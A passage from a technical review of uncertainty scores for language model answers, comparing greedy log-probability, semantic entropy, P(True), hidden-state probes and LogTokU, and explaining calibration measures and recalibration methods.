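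The rivals were two versions of entropy over wordings and three versions of semantic entropy. Each used ten sampled answers, at a temperature chosen on separate questions to suit the method. The average AUROC over the 18 settings was 0.721 for the single greedy answer and 0.707 for the best rival, discrete semantic entropy, which ignores log-probabilities and only counts how many of the ten samples share each meaning. These are the averages over the six models:

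| Answers and grading | One greedy answer | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences, model as judge | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The greedy score beat all five other methods in 13 of the 18 settings, though its lead over the best of them was statistically significant in only five settings. Comparing it with the best alternative in each setting is demanding, because someone choosing a method in advance wouldn't know which alternative would do best on their task.

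The gain in accuracy is small. The greedy score's lead of 0.014 means it correctly orders 14 more out of every 1,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. When each method withheld the 20% of answers it rated least certain, 72.9% of the remaining answers were correct with the greedy score, compared with 72.0% for length-normalised entropy, the best rival on this measure. The stronger argument for the greedy score is that it matches these methods with about a tenth of the computation.

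The average also hides large differences between models. With the instruction-tuned 70B model, the greedy score lost in all three settings, including full sentences, where its AUROC was 0.562, compared with 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy. Semantic entropy also did better on full sentences for both versions of Falcon Mamba. On average, the greedy score led discrete semantic entropy by 0.023 over the base models but by only 0.004 over the instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use.

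The greedy score's performance also depended on the kind of question. It beat every rival in 14 of 18 settings on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open it did so in only six, tied in one and lost in 11. When the models answered NQ-Open questions in full sentences, its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.59 across the six models, barely better than guessing, and no sampling method scored above 0.58.

### Which answer to score

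The argument applies to the most probable answer, so log-probability should be a worse signal of error when the model writes a less probable one. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA by changing the decoding method and scoring the single answer each method produced. The log-probability of a greedy answer was a clearly better signal than that of a randomly sampled answer.

The same formula has a different interpretation when the answer is sampled at random instead of decoded greedily. The negative log-probability of one random sample is a single-draw estimate of the entropy, which is about as noisy as such an estimate can be. Many applications sample their answers at a temperature above zero, and adding up the log-probabilities of such an answer does not give the score that did well in these experiments. A developer could get that score by running the question again with greedy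 decoding, but this requires generating a second answer, and the score would measure confidence in a text that the user may not have seen.

They also tested the mean log-probability of the greedy answer. Dividing by length lowered the AUROC in all 18 settings. The drop was about 0.01 for short phrases, while the average for full sentences fell from 0.62 to 0.55. They attribute the drop to dilution.

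Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because the sum also penalises length. If longer answers are wrong more often, or graders mark them wrong more often, this penalty itself helps the sum identify wrong answers. That would also help explain why neither the sum nor the mean was consistently better in other experiments on translation and short factual answers.

Beam search gives another way to test the theory. It usually finds a more probable answer than greedy decoding, so it should give a better estimate of the min-entropy and therefore a better score. Aichberger and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with answers from a five-beam search. These are the averages over the six models:

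| Answers and grading | Greedy answer | Beam-search answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| Full sentences, model as judge | 0.617 | 0.572 |

The results for short phrases agree with the theory, though the gain is tiny. For full sentences, the score got worse with all six models. It fell below discrete semantic entropy, which averaged 0.583 on the same answers. Its overall lead over discrete semantic entropy shrank from 0.014 to 0.009.

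The comparison is imperfect because beam search also changed the answers being graded, and some of the sampling methods' results fell too. Still, if the probability of the top answer were the right measure for full sentences, estimating it more closely should not have made the score this much worse. The greedy score's success on sentences therefore seems to depend on something other than how well it approximates the min-entropy.

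None of these tests used answers of a paragraph or more. Aichberger and colleagues expect the results to carry over to longer answers, because earlier work on semantic entropy handled biographies by splitting them into factual claims and turning each claim into a short question. That would support using the score in a system that does the same splitting, but it is little evidence that the summed log-probability of a whole page would work as a signal of errors.

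Token probabilities have a practical advantage for scoring single claims inside a long answer. Vashurin and colleagues point out that sampling methods don't work directly on a claim, because another sample may never mention it.

### How the grading affects the result

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers right or wrong. People can't read tens of thousands of answers for every experiment, so researchers use automatic graders, some of which penalise longer answers.

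Word overlap, for example, is usually measured with F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.33, because only one of the five words left after the grader drops "the" matches the reference. With the common cutoff of 0.5, the grader marks this answer wrong. When the reference is a single word, any answer of three or more words fails.

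The longer answer also tends to have a lower summed log-probability. A correct answer then gets both a low score and a bad grade, which raises the AUROC. Santilli and colleagues warn about this interaction. They compared word-overlap grading, language-model judges and human annotators, and concluded that researchers should prefer the language-model judges.

The results of Aichberger and colleagues fit this concern to some extent. On the same short answers, the greedy score beat discrete semantic entropy by about 0.02 AUROC with word-overlap grading and 0.01 with a model as judge. But the AUROC of both methods dropped by about 0.1 between the two graders, so most of that drop is not specific to the summed log-probability.

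*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem directly. Three of its four authors had also written the G-NLL paper, so this isn't an independent test of the score, though some of the results are unfavorable to G-NLL.

They first separate random grading errors from systematic ones. If a grader flips each label at random with probability *p*, and right and wrong answers are equally common, the measured value is

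$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC} \times (1 - 2p) + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method moves towards 0.5, but their order stays the same. Systematic errors, such as a grader marking down long answers, can change the order because they affect some methods more than others.

Some of the systematic errors were software bugs. Two common overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE-2, count matching runs of words, up to four in a row for BLEU and two for ROUGE-2. The widely used code for them returns zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than the longest run the measure counts. Most reference answers in these question sets are one or two words long, so the code marks many correct answers as completely wrong.

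Ielanskyi and colleagues then measured how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent performance by picking a convenient grader. They compared 14 scores on several question sets and counted how often each came in the top three. They did this once with the results averaged over many language-model judges, and once with whichever grader favoured the score most:

| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable grader |
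|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| Greedy summed log-probability | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

A method picked at random would rank in the top three 21% of the time. With averaged judges, the greedy sum ranked there more often than that, but length-normalised semantic entropy did so more often still. With a convenient grader, the greedy sum beat every other method in the table, so an honest researcher who used that grader would have reported it as the best.

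The third row is also worrying because the number of tokens in the answer, without any probabilities, was in the top three nearly as often as the greedy sum. This suggests that much of the sum's success on these questions comes from length. Whether this is a fault depends on why long answers are marked wrong more often. A model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, in which case length is a real sign of error. But if the grader tends to mark long answers wrong because of their length, the signal disappears when a person grades them.

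Language-model judges have their own problems. Their verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, with the choice of judge and even between two runs of the same one. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using a single judge could give a measured AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging over four judges halved it, and there was little benefit beyond about ten. (Short verdicts are cheap, and all the judging for their experiments cost about $40.)

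For comparison, the greedy score led by 0.014 in the 2024 experiment, which used one judge model. That lead is more reliable than the comparison suggests, because the same judge graded every method's answers and the lead is an average over 18 settings. But in the settings where the scores were closer, a different judge could easily have changed which method won.

The cleanest solution is to use tasks that need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested the scores on programming problems, where a program passes or fails its tests, and on writing tasks with rules that software can check. The greedy sum was among the methods that did well on code, which is some evidence that it can work on outputs much longer than a phrase. No method did well on everything, and the simple ones were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

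They also found that all the methods did poorly with base models, beating a random score by less than they did with other models. This further complicates the 2024 result, because most of the greedy score's lead over sampling came from base models.

### Methods that the greedy score has not beaten

Aichberger and colleagues describe their score as state of the art, but they compared it only with five versions of entropy. They chose these methods to compare scoring rules, which is reasonable for testing the theory, but the results don't show how the score compares with methods that aren't derived from a scoring rule.

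Vashurin and colleagues covered more of these methods in 2024, across question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. They write that low-compute scores based on token probabilities are "often on par with more computationally demanding techniques". This more modest claim fits both sets of results from Aichberger's group.

They also cite earlier work in which P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, beat the sequence probability on models with about 70 billion parameters or more. P(True) needs one additional pass through the model, which takes far less computation than generating ten samples. But Ielanskyi and colleagues found no task on which P(True) stood out. Their models were mostly smaller, which may explain the difference.

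In a newer and larger comparison, two sampling-based methods, Deg and EigV, performed best overall. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using TriviaQA, school maths problems and short programming problems. The models answered both directly and with written reasoning first.

Both methods sample several answers and measure how similar each pair is, for instance by the share of words they have in common or by using a second model to check whether one answer implies the other. Deg is based on the average similarity, so it gives high uncertainty when the answers have little in common. EigV is a smoothed count of the different answers, ranging from 1 when all the samples agree to the number of samples when no two are alike. Unlike semantic entropy, neither method requires deciding whether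 two answers mean exactly the same thing, so partial agreement still counts.

This result doesn't directly contradict the one from 2024. Aichberger and colleagues did not include Deg or EigV in their comparison. Ou and colleagues judged methods on seven measures, covering calibration and coverage as well as ranking, so a method could be the best overall without having the best AUROC on short answers. They also report that how well every kind of method worked depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

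The evidence therefore supports the greedy score as a strong default for short factual answers, where it has matched or slightly beaten entropy estimates that need about ten times as much compute. The evidence doesn't show that it is the best method, even for short answers. A new method that needs ten samples should at least beat the greedy score, under more than one grader, before anyone adopts it.

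Regardless of these rankings, Deg and EigV have the advantage of needing only the text of the answers. Customers can therefore use them with commercial models that return no log-probabilities, if they are willing to pay for several answers to each question.

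## Why a probable sentence can be a wrong answer

Sequence log-probability measures how likely the model was to write one particular string, but a user wants to know whether the claim in that string is true. The model's probability for the claim is the total probability of all the strings that make it. This total can be high even when the particular string has a low probability, and a claim with a high total can still be false.

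### Wording, meaning and truth

Suppose a model answers three questions. When asked for the capital of Australia, it splits a probability of 0.90 among five phrasings of the right answer: "Canberra" (0.25), "It's Canberra." (0.20), "The capital is Canberra." (0.18), "Canberra, Australia" (0.15) and "That would be Canberra." (0.12). It gives "Sydney" the remaining 0.10. When asked for the capital of Turkey, it gives "Istanbul" 0.55 and "Ankara" 0.45. When asked for the largest desert in the world, it gives "The Sahara" 0.97 and "Antarctica", the right answer, 0.03.

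| Question | Most probable string | Correct? | Probability of the wording | Probability of the meaning | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra" | yes | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Capital of Turkey | "Istanbul" | no | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Largest desert | "The Sahara" | no | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

The correct answer "Canberra" has a log-probability of −1.39 and the wrong answer "Istanbul" has −0.60, so a system that uses this score to withhold answers would withhold "Canberra" first. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings of each answer corrects this order, but "the Sahara", which is also wrong, still ranks as the most trustworthy answer by every measure in the table.

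The same splitting can make a wrong answer the most probable string. If a right answer has a total probability of 0.60 split equally among five wordings, and a wrong answer has 0.40 in a single wording, the wrong string is the most probable because each correct wording has a probability of only 0.12. Asking for only a name or number reduces the problem, because there are fewer ways to write one.

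A model can assign high probability to a response that doesn't answer the question. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to decline unanswerable questions write "I don't know" with as little uncertainty as they write a well-known fact.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to remove the effect of wording. The method usually samples about ten answers to the same question. A second, smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster if each follows from the other. The check has to run in both directions because "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" implies "Canberra" but not the reverse, and the founding date could be wrong.

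The next step gives each cluster a probability. One version divides the sequence probability of each sampled answer by the total for all *n* samples, then adds up the results within each cluster $C_k$:

$$p(C_k) = \sum_{y \in C_k} \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(y_j \mid x)}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p(C_k) \log p(C_k)$$

Discrete semantic entropy instead uses each cluster's share of the samples as $p(C_k)$. If seven of ten samples mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten have the same meaning and 2.30 if each has a different meaning.

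*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with the mean log-probability on four small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B). It used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). Averaged over the four models, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC on all three sets: 0.83 against 0.65 for the mean log-probability on TriviaQA, 0.76 against 0.66 on BioASQ, and 0.70 against 0.62 on MedicalQA.

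These gaps are far wider than those Aichberger and colleagues found, where the greedy answer's summed log-probability slightly beat semantic entropy on average. This may be partly because Phillips and colleagues used the mean, which did worse than the sum in every setting of the Aichberger experiment. The results from Phillips and colleagues are good evidence that grouping by meaning helps, but not that it beats the sum.

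### Errors that the model repeats in every sample

Semantic entropy can detect an error only if the samples disagree. When a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were correct.

Phillips and colleagues call this the "confidently wrong" regime. It was clearest with Qwen on TriviaQA, where a large group of questions with semantic entropy near zero had both right and wrong answers. How much this matters depends on the model. On the same questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.75 for Gemma.

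An AUROC computed over the whole test set can hide this failure, because selective prediction at a strict error limit uses only the most confident answers. For Ministral on BioASQ, Phillips and colleagues found that neither semantic entropy nor mean log-probability could bring the error rate down to 15% without declining nearly every question. The threshold that met a strict limit on their calibration questions allowed many more errors on new questions. But their test sets had only about 150 questions each, so the error rates at strict limits are estimated from a few dozen answers at most.

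Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors. They took the greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve, at least in these two families.

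They then tested several confidence scores on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each test set mixed right answers with only one of the two kinds of error. These are the average AUROC values over the four models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA:

| Score | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
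| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Among the scores that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. Its poor result on repeated errors is partly due to how Tan and colleagues selected them, since they chose errors whose samples all agree. Some right answers have samples that disagree, so right answers tend to score as less certain than these errors, and the AUROC of semantic entropy falls below 0.5. Token probabilities did little better than chance on repeated errors, even though the selection did not put them at the same disadvantage, because two answers with the same meaning can still differ in probability.

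It is hard to say how common repeated errors are because the count depends on the questions and the sampling. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some datasets, nearly half of the answers a model repeated in every sample were wrong. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as expected, since a lower temperature makes samples more alike.

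Popular misconceptions can lead a model to repeat the same error, because its training text repeats them too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, using five samples per question. The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. Both are close to zero, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

Sampling varies the answer but keeps the question fixed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) suggests varying the question as well, and separates errors that survive every rewording from errors that disappear under at least one. An answer that a model repeats ten times to one wording may therefore change under another, which gives a system another chance to catch it. (The paper calls the persistent errors "confabulations", while the literature on semantic entropy uses that word for the errors that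 vary.)

Not all errors are this hard to detect. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the few positions in an answer where the model settles on its content and token entropy rises sharply. In nine Qwen and Llama models, the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 at that point in between 16% and 47% of wrong answers. A score that uses the whole distribution could detect the uncertainty in those cases.

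### Open questions with several good answers

A good answer can also have low probability when a question has many good answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the example "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. A model that divides its probability among good answers for all three meanings has higher semantic entropy than a model that nearly always gives the same nonsensical answer.

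Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over four correct answers, and another spreads it evenly over four answers of which only one is correct. The first model is always right and the second is right a quarter of the time, but both assign each answer a log-probability of −1.39 and have a semantic entropy of 1.39, so neither score shows which model is more accurate.

Ilia and Aziz propose a confidence score called PROBAR, which is the fraction of sampled answers that are adequate, even if their meanings differ. They sample ten answers and ask a judge whether each is an acceptable reply to the question. If the judge made no mistakes, PROBAR would be 1 and about 0.25 for the two models above.

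PROBAR was tested on OPT models, an older family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering ambiguous factual questions, and predicting the next word of a text. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than entropy, semantic entropy and a version of P(True) on both clear and ambiguous questions.

That last result suggests another explanation for the gain. The judge on the passage questions was Mistral NeMo, a newer model than OPT. A judge that can tell which answers are acceptable may add knowledge that the answering model lacks, which would help even if every question had only one right answer. The experiment supports the point that varied answers aren't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from accepting varied answers and how much from the judge's added knowledge.

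A threshold on plain log-probability that was chosen using questions with one right answer, such as "Who was the first US president?", will reject too many good answers to open questions, such as "Name a US president." The two kinds of question should have separate thresholds.

### Whether softmax discards the strength of the evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that the raw scores (logits) can show whether a model has learned many answers to a question or none. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most probable first name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would be correct. When they asked about the future of the universe, an unsolved problem, the model assigned high probability to one hypothesis.

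One explanation is that softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores. Two tokens with scores of 20 and 18 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with scores of 30 and 28. The higher scores may mean that the model saw more relevant examples in training, but softmax discards this information.

Their method, LogTokU, takes the *K* highest raw scores at each position and treats them as amounts of evidence, $\alpha_1 \dots \alpha_K$. It computes two quantities. One is similar to an entropy and measures how evenly the evidence divides among the tokens. The other measures how little evidence there is in total:

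$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

For the two pairs above, this gives 0.050 and 0.033, so the second pair counts as better supported. A token is unreliable if the product of the two quantities is high, which happens when the evidence is both weak and evenly divided. An answer's score is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

Ma, Chen and colleagues compared LogTokU with other uncertainty measures on TruthfulQA, using six LLaMA-2 and Llama 3 models. When they graded the answers with an automatic text-similarity measure, the average AUROC was 0.73 for LogTokU, 0.68 for token entropy, 0.65 for token probability and 0.54 for semantic entropy. When they used a language model as the judge, LogTokU fell to 0.61, token entropy to 0.58 and token probability to 0.56, while semantic entropy rose to 0.57. LogTokU still had the highest average, but its lead over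 token entropy shrank from about 0.05 to 0.03.

As the LogTokU paper notes, softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, but it's less clear that this level measures evidence. Adding 10 to every raw score of a model would leave its probabilities and its text unchanged, yet LogTokU would rate the model as better informed. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly push the level to be meaningful.

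Ma, Chen and colleagues reply that training raises the overall level of the raw scores anyway. A training step of size η raises the correct token's raw score by $\eta(1-p)$, where *p* is its probability, and lowers every other token's raw score by η times that token's probability. They prove that this increases the total raw score of the top *K* tokens, as long as the correct token is among them. But over the whole vocabulary, the increases and decreases cancel exactly. The top-*K* total rises only by η times the probability outside the top *K*, which is 0.01η if the top *K* tokens already hold 99% of the probability. The proof also assumes that training can adjust each raw score separately, whereas a real network computes all of them from shared parameters. So the theorem doesn't establish that familiar questions end up with higher raw scores than unfamiliar ones.

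The level of the raw scores could still be informative in practice. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues averaged the raw scores of the written tokens over several samples, using Qwen3-8B and a 21-billion-parameter ERNIE model. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, this average reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. But the paper compared this method only with semantic entropy. Ordinary log-probabilities also vary between such questions, so the result doesn't show that raw scores contain information that probabilities lack.

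LogTokU also needs raw scores, which most commercial services don't return, and Ma, Chen and colleagues say it doesn't work for distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's probabilities. The method may be worth trying on an open-weight model with labelled answers to check it against, but the theory is too weak to justify trusting it without that check.

### Asking the model, or reading its internal state

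Other methods try to estimate directly whether the answer is right. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, so it should depend less on how many ways the answer can be phrased. But the same model produces both the answer and the score, so a model that has wrongly learned that the Sahara is the largest desert will probably rate that answer as true. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, P(True) fell from 0.79 to 0.66 on repeated errors, a smaller drop than that of semantic entropy.

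Verbalised confidence is simpler. The model outputs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, for example "90%", and the software reads the number. This works with any service that returns text, but the model has learned to write these numbers, and they may not match the probabilities inside the network.

A hidden-state probe takes as input the numbers that the network computes internally at a chosen position. It is trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so it can detect patterns that accompany errors even when the output distribution looks certain. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe for each model and question set, each on about 700 labelled questions. These probes use the state at the end of the prompt, so they predict whether the answer will be correct before the model has written anything.

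Their probe had an average AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy, and was also slightly behind on the two medical sets. But it often gave different scores to questions that all had a semantic entropy of zero. For Qwen on TriviaQA, combining the two measures raised the AUROC to 0.91, from 0.84 for semantic entropy alone and 0.89 for the probe alone. For Ministral on MedicalQA, combining them lowered it to 0.63, from 0.77 for semantic entropy alone. The probe alone reached just 0.57 there, and the model answered only 23% of the questions correctly.

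A probe can also use the internal state of a model other than the one that answered. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely share repeated errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. They fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's internal state, and combined it with the probe on the answering model. This raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a second model with 3 billion parameters raised it from 0.83 to at most 0.85, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. Larger models contain more knowledge, which probably explains part of the gain here too.

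*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) extended probes to long answers, with models of up to 405 billion parameters. A probe that read a single answer performed about as well as methods that need many samples, and used up to 100 times less computation. The probes also worked when a smaller open model read text from other models, so a customer could check a commercial model's output without access to its internal state.

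| Score | What it measures | Extra computation | Labels needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Probability of this wording | Almost none | None | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Spread over meanings | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | None | Text is enough |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on its own answer | One short pass | None | Token probabilities |
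| Verbalised confidence | The number the model states | A short reply | None | Text |
| Hidden-state probe | Internal patterns that accompany errors | Very little | Hundreds or more | Internal state |

A drawback of probes is that they may need new labels for each kind of question. When Tan and colleagues trained their probes on one question set and tested them on the other, the AUROC on repeated errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75, which was still higher than the AUROC of P(True) or token probabilities.

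### Long answers to science questions

Most of these results come from answers only a few words long. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested four confidence scores on long answers that include the model's reasoning. Twelve models wrote 685,000 responses to questions ranging from primary-school maths to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest maths problems to 2,403 on GPQA.

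The tests included P(True), verbalised confidence, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and answer consistency. CCP multiplies token-level confidences, each based on whether the token's likely alternatives would change the meaning. Answer consistency measures how many of ten sampled full responses reach the same conclusion. It resembles the version of semantic entropy that counts samples, but it compares only the final answers, not the reasoning.

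Answer consistency was the only score whose values matched how often the answers were right. Verbalised confidence was high almost regardless of whether the answer was correct, though OpenAI's gpt-oss models did slightly better on the hardest questions. P(True) was often close to 1 for both right and wrong answers. CCP was nearly zero for every answer because it is a product over hundreds or thousands of tokens. At a confidence of 0.99 per token, a 286-token answer scores 0.06 and a 2,403-token answer scores about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

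Müller and colleagues link the failure of P(True) to a separate test in which models picked an answer by writing a single letter. Many models tuned to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. P(True) depends on the probability of a one-word verdict, so the same tendency would push it towards 0 or 1.

But this study measured calibration, and P(True) could still rank answers well even if its values are useless as percentages. Müller and colleagues calculated AUROC but did not use it to judge the methods. Their main summary measure also gives every confidence range equal weight, even those with very few answers, which makes it unreliable for a score that is nearly always close to 1. They left out perplexity because it doesn't run from 0 to 1, and semantic entropy because it takes a lot of computation and they consider it a method for single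 claims rather than whole answers. They also didn't test plain sequence log-probability.

The study therefore can't show how well log-probability ranks long answers. The sharp drop in CCP's performance gives some reason to doubt that it ranks them well, since the plain sum also counts every token of the reasoning. Answer consistency avoids this problem by using only the conclusion. It needs ten full responses and a way to extract and compare their conclusions, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice option but much harder for an essay. It also gives full confidence to a wrong conclusion that all ten responses share. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that this happened systematically on their questions, but Tan and colleagues found enough such errors on short factual questions that agreement alone is not a safe reason to trust an answer.

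## What calibration changes and what it leaves alone

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right. Müller and colleagues judged confidence scores for long science answers by this standard. But deciding which answers to withhold depends on how the scores rank the answers, and the ranking can be good even when the scores are badly calibrated. Recalibration adjusts the values to fit labelled data. It often leaves the system's choices unchanged, but it does change them in some common situations.

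### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose 100 answers fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
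| 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, |\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. The score is overconfident because accuracy is below confidence in every bin.

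The result depends on where the bins start and end, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. A variant called adaptive calibration error puts the same number of answers in each bin, so no bin's accuracy depends on only a few answers.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that a score is useful. The system in the example is right 66% of the time, so a score of 0.66 for every answer would have an ECE of zero and couldn't separate any right answer from a wrong one. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both faults. The table compares three sets of scores for the same answers, assuming that every answer in a bin has the same score and counting ties as half in the AUROC:

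| Scores for the three groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.220 |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.200 |
| 0.66 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.224 |

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. They argue that, of two models that are both right 90% of the time, the calibrated one is better because its confidence shows which answers are wrong. But a model with that accuracy would also be calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, and its confidence would then not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The benefit they describe therefore comes mostly from good ranking.

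They have a stronger case when someone has to read the number. A doctor who sees "95%" will reasonably take it to mean that one such answer in twenty is wrong. Model developers don't give users much help with this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. (They describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey.)

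### Why recalibration often changes nothing

In the table above, changing the scores from 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50 to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 removed all the calibration error without changing the AUROC. Any strictly increasing function *h* leaves the AUROC unchanged, because *h*(*a*) > *h*(*b*) whenever *a* > *b*, so a right answer that scored above a wrong one still does.

The risk-coverage curve doesn't change either. A system that answered when the score was above *t* can now answer when the calibrated score is above *h*(*t*), and it will answer the same questions. In the example, answering only the top group gives 50% coverage and 20% risk with either set of scores.

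A badly calibrated sequence log-probability can therefore still be a good filter. The probability of 0.25 for "Canberra" understated the chance that the answer was right, but selection still works if wrong answers usually score lower. Likewise, post-training can make a model overconfident without making its ranking worse, if it inflates the scores without changing their order.

### Three ways to recalibrate

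Platt scaling turns any score *s* into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

Fitting *a* and *b* requires answers from the model that someone has graded as right or wrong. A fitting program chooses the values that make those grades most probable. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, for example, a summed log-probability of −0.28 becomes 0.77 and a sum of −2 becomes 0.38. The ranking of answers stays the same as long as *a* is positive. A negative *a* would mean that higher scores went with more errors in the labelled data.

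Isotonic regression uses the same right-or-wrong grades but doesn't assume any particular curve. It finds the non-decreasing function that best fits the grades by merging neighbouring answers whenever a lower-scored group is more accurate than a higher-scored one. The ten answers from the start of this subject were, from the highest score to the lowest, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Isotonic regression gives the first three a probability of 1, the next four 0.75, the next two 0.5 and the last one 0.

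The map never reverses the order of two answers, but it isn't strictly increasing, so it can create ties. A threshold can no longer separate the four answers at 0.75. On these ten answers the ties raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86, but only because the map was fitted to their grades and merged answers that were in the wrong order. It also gives three answers a probability of 1 based on only three successes. With so few labels, Platt scaling is safer because it fits only two parameters.

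Temperature scaling changes the distribution over options before anyone computes the score. *Temperature* here is the number *T* that divides the raw scores, and the new probability of option *y* is

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

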